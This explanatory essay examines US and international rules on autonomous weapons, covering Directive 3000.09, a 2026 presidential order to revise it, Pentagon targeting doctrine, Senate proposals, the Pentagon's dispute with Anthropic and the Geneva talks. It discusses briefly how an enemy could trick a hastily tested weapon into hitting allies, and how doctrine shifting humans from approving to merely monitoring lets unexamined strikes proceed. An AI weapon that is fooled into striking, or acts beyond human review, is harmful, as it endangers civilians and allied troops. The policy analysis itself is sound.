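International law sets the minimum a commander must do before an attack, and her government can require more. How much its rules add depends on what they require her to find out or approve, and what they allow her to stop. Even a detailed policy can require fairly little of the officer who launches the weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Pentagon last revised the policy in January 2023 and kept its core unchanged. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Just Security explains that operators need not control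 a weapon constantly, but the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the surroundings.

Other conditions concern the weapon itself. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, listed the main ones in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Weapons must work as intended, stay within a limited area, let people end their use, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. A weapon that can't keep to the time and area its commander intended must break off the engagement or seek an operator's input. Senior officials review development, testing and fielding, with some exceptions. But DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has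 disclosed little about how it applies this review to specific weapons.

Most of this work falls to engineers, testers and officials in Washington. A colonel receives a radar-hunting munition that others have already tested and approved, with limits on where and how long it searches. The directive sets no numerical limits on search time, search area or strikes, so a six-hour search over a port could comply if the responsible officers judged it appropriate and lawful. The colonel must also decide whether the area where she plans to use the weapon resembles the test range.

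The policy refers to commander's intent in its definition of failure. The 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it, this includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A munition that hits a farmer's lorry instead of the radar the colonel meant to target has clearly failed by this definition. The school in Minab is harder to classify because planners meant to hit that building, which their database listed as a military facility, so the weapon arguably did what its users intended.

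The Pentagon can also waive the directive's requirements. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress requires the defense secretary to report each waiver to its defense committees within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. A weapon could be in use for a month before any lawmaker learned of the waiver.

### The order to rewrite it

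On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

One stated aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after Trump signed it, Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a recommendation from targeting software. He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

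Gallego worried that the Pentagon would shorten testing, and that an enemy might then trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians to get the ally to close its bases or airspace to the United States. The enemy could do this without firing a shot if it found a way to fool the weapon, much as tape on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this weakness, since they measure how a weapon performs when nobody is trying to fool it.

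Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-recognition experiment with Lauren Kahn, was the Pentagon official in charge of updating the directive in 2022. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says that the current version can accommodate new technology and that a revision doesn't worry him much, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have reason to want reliable weapons, but they don't always get them. American forces went to war in 2003 with an identification system that had already performed poorly in exercises. Horowitz would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

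Much of the software that now affects targeting falls outside the directive, which covers weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security also finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions apply to "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks.

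If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's view, a program that ranked 400 vehicles and showed a commander 20 might need the kind of review a missile gets. Reviewers would then examine the ranking, where much of the decision takes place. They would also have far more to review, since programmers can change a ranking far more often than engineers redesign a missile.

### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026, while the directive was awaiting revision, the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. The doctrine points to a different role for commanders. Bloomberg, which reviewed the text, reported on it in June in an article that NDTV also carried. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but AI will initiate them in later ones while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint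 force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

An officer who only monitors strikes can still stop one, but any she has no time to examine go ahead instead of waiting for her approval. Suppose software proposes 60 strikes in an hour and she can examine 40 of them properly. She is equally attentive and formally in charge under either arrangement, but the other 20 strikes wait if each needs her approval and go ahead unexamined if she only monitors.

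Under the doctrine, commanders should also avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and they remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply any, so commanders do not yet know what they must check before allowing a strike that relies on AI.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the statement describes present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the official did not define "critical", and an army that automated more decisions could call fewer of them critical.

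Another official went further, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon, but in that sense a landmine also has a human in the loop, because a soldier lays it.

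The doctrine also gives AI a more promising job, checking whether data from several sources agree. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a target list with public map sites and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, and it would take commanders little time.

### A new command, and pressure to move faster

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. An armed service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

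For defences against drones, much of this is sensible. A unit that waits months for a jammer or an interceptor may lose soldiers, and a second review of the same machine may add nothing. But any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If approvals need no explanation, an unsure official will find it easier to approve. Much also depends on who decides whether a software update is a "material change". The memo does not change the rules on operational use.

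The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also has a tight schedule. Vincent obtained a 30 November memo in which officials promised to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October. A four-star officer would lead the headquarters, which would bring together drone programmes now spread across the armed services. Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons quickly, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

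That mission concerns supply and speed, and it doesn't mention testing or human judgement. But the memo also tasked the planners with directing the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, which could affect both. If those careers keep people with the same systems for years, they could produce something like the handlers that Roff and Danks proposed. If they only train more operators, commanders will have more drones but not necessarily anyone who knows the drones' faults.

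Congress must authorise any new unified command. The planners were to discuss the powers they want with lawmakers by the end of December, but they also wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a similar command, whose duties would include training and doctrine. In June it added a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

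Under the committee's text, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. Controllers would receive enough data to monitor the system, and the military would keep records of the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, which would make it harder for a defense secretary to drop.

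These requirements are much more specific than "appropriate" judgement, and a commander could check whether her equipment met them. Read strictly, they would rule out a radar-hunting munition without a radio link, since nobody can supervise it or take control of it after launch, unless a timer that disarms it counted as enough. The records would also have to survive the munition's explosion or leave the munition before it. But as NOTUS points out, the bill doesn't describe what human judgement would look like. An officer could have every control the bill requires and still not know enough about the target to use them.

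Another provision would create a store of information about failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help commanders because a single unit may never see a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 200 launches, a unit that makes 20 launches has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, while 50 such units together would expect to see it five times. Soldiers would still have to report what they saw, and they may avoid doing so if each report invites blame.

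The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, which is the kind of test needed to address Gallego's worry. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few people to run the tests.

The committee would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. The committee wants the Pentagon to study whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills, a reasonable concern if jamming may leave them without it. The House committee's version has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's framework.

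### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also restrict commanders through the terms on which they sell software. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm. Anthropic had not refused military work in general, and American forces used its tools in operations against Iran.

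NDTV reports two reasons for Anthropic's restriction on weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company also held that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could address the concern about reliability, but not the objection to leaving that decision to a machine.

Hegseth objected that a supplier should not stop the armed forces from doing what the law allows. The Pentagon's view of responsibility gives this some support. An official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. If officers answer for a strike, it is reasonable for them and an elected government to decide which lawful tools to use. A commander also needs to know before a battle what her software will do, and she can't plan around a condition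 that a company might interpret differently halfway through a war.

"Any lawful use" does not settle whether a weapon is reliable enough, however. A system can be lawful for a particular attack and still fail more often than a careful commander would accept. The Pentagon can reply that it tests weapons itself and doesn't need a supplier to do it, but that reply depends on the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon has orders to rewrite. A maker's doubts are also evidence about reliability, whether or not the maker should have a veto, and a commander would want to know the reasons for them.

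The two sides disagreed about who decides when the Pentagon's AI should start selecting or striking targets on its own, more than about what it does now. The Pentagon says its AI does neither on its own today, so by its account the restriction would not have stopped any current use.

### Britain, Russia and China

In June, British defence officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. There is no sign yet of a change in British policy.

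If Britain did drop the requirement, a British commander would no longer have to approve each target. Any limits on area, time and type of target would then matter much more, because they would have to control what the weapon attacks in place of her approval. The official's point about adversaries is the familiar argument that rivals could act faster, which is strong for missile defence and weaker elsewhere.

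British diplomats have been more guarded in public. In September they attended a Geneva meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript rather than an official record, shows the British delegate asking for a way forward that could win broad support, but not calling for a binding treaty.

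Russia's delegate told the same meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but that states should decide what form it takes. Under this position, a Russian commander has to meet only the requirements Moscow chooses to set. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for contact with an operator, but a state that sets its own test could say it was under human control because somebody chose the city and launched it. Russia also argued that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of some, but a government would have to show it with results.

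In a brief statement, China's delegate supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted states to agree the next step by consensus. The statement did not cover what a Chinese commander must know or approve.

### The text agreed in September

A week before that meeting, a group of government experts had finished three years of talks. On 4 September the group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 states had reached consensus (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). The elements are not binding, and the experts left open whether any later instrument would be binding.

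The group's Dutch chair told delegates that the text calls for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and for measures that let people understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. An Italian delegate described this control as direct or indirect. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase, and that a weapon may perform functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On this reading, the colonel's first order, for thirty minutes over farmland, would be the normal way to exercise control.

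The definition may have more practical effect. The chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Anduril's Altius drone would apparently count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text, but the way its users operate it would make it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The advantage of a capability test is that an army can't escape the rules by promising to keep a person involved. It would also cover weapons that a person really does control.

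The chair also said that, for groups of targets, a weapon falls outside the definition if people have picked out a particular formation, but within it if they have named only a class of objects and left the software to choose among them. A weapon ordered to attack any radar of one model in a square is therefore autonomous. The case of the tanks that scatter before the drones arrive is still unclear, because people chose the formation but can no longer say which vehicles belong to it.

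Several governments regretted what the group had cut to reach agreement. Brazil's delegate said that earlier drafts had covered reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the final text had also diluted the prohibitions. A weapon's reliability, predictability and traceability are largely what a commander would need to know before relying on it. France and the United States wanted more work on how to review modified systems. Until states agree on that, each army will decide for itself whether an overnight update needs a new legal review.

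### Geneva in November, and the case for a treaty

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

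Far more states wanted binding rules than the result suggests. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, and it said that over 95 supported a treaty during the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

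The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses how little users know in advance about a weapon's strikes, which is the starting point of the case for a treaty. Existing law obliges a commander to judge the harm she expects, but it doesn't specify how long or over how wide an area a weapon may search. Lawyers in two armies could disagree about whether that duty allows a weapon to search over a port for six hours. Austria's delegate warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

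The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would be much easier to apply than a duty to weigh harm. A captain ordered to release a weapon that targets people could refuse by citing the ban, without having to show that the attack would be disproportionate. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals may get these weapons more easily. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories making the weapons they buy.

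Those who think existing law is enough reply that it already covers every attack, whatever the weapon. Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement add no new legal standard, and that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty, without the states that build and use these weapons, would hardly be effective.

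The defenders of existing law are right about its principles, since attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. But armies share only part of that law, although its defenders assume they share all of it. Turkey, like the United States, has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey told the meeting that even duties the experts had worded as "must" apply to each state only as far as its own obligations go. American, Turkish and French commanders could therefore launch the same munition under different written rules.

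Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where one state could not block them. A treaty made there could bind the states that joined and give their commanders clearer limits, but the United States and Russia could stay outside it. Even states that joined would struggle to verify one another's software.
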